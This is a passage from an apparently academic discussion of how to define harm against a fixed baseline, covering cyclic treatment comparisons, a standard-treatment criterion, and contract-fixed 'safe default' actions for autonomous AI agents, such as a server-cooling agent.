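At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that compared each new treatment only with its current one could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, judging each switch an improvement, and leave most patients worse off than with no treatment. Comparing every treatment with the same fixed reference prevents this cycle, because each treatment then has a single harm rate.

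Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. The choice of standard affects which treatments count as harmful but not their order, because we subtract the standard's average utility from that of every treatment. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three tuberculosis treatments average 3.5 and tie. A designer who only needs to choose between options could therefore do without a default. But she would lose the distinction that Richens and colleagues wanted to draw, since their two treatments have the same recovery rate and would also tie.

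Another proposal is to set the default by contract. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of an agent's actions, allows the contract to specify the null action. For each action the agent intends, the contract also fixes a "safe default", the option that preserves the intent while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The operator cannot change this default after seeing the price, so they cannot choose the comparison that makes an action look cheapest.

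That is a sensible protection against manipulation, and it would help with harm scores too. But because the default must preserve the intent, the safe default is often not inaction. If the cooling agent intends to keep the servers running, sending no call to an overheating room would not qualify as a safe default. Handing over to the operator might qualify if she is quick, and the parties would have to decide whether to rely on her when they signed the contract.
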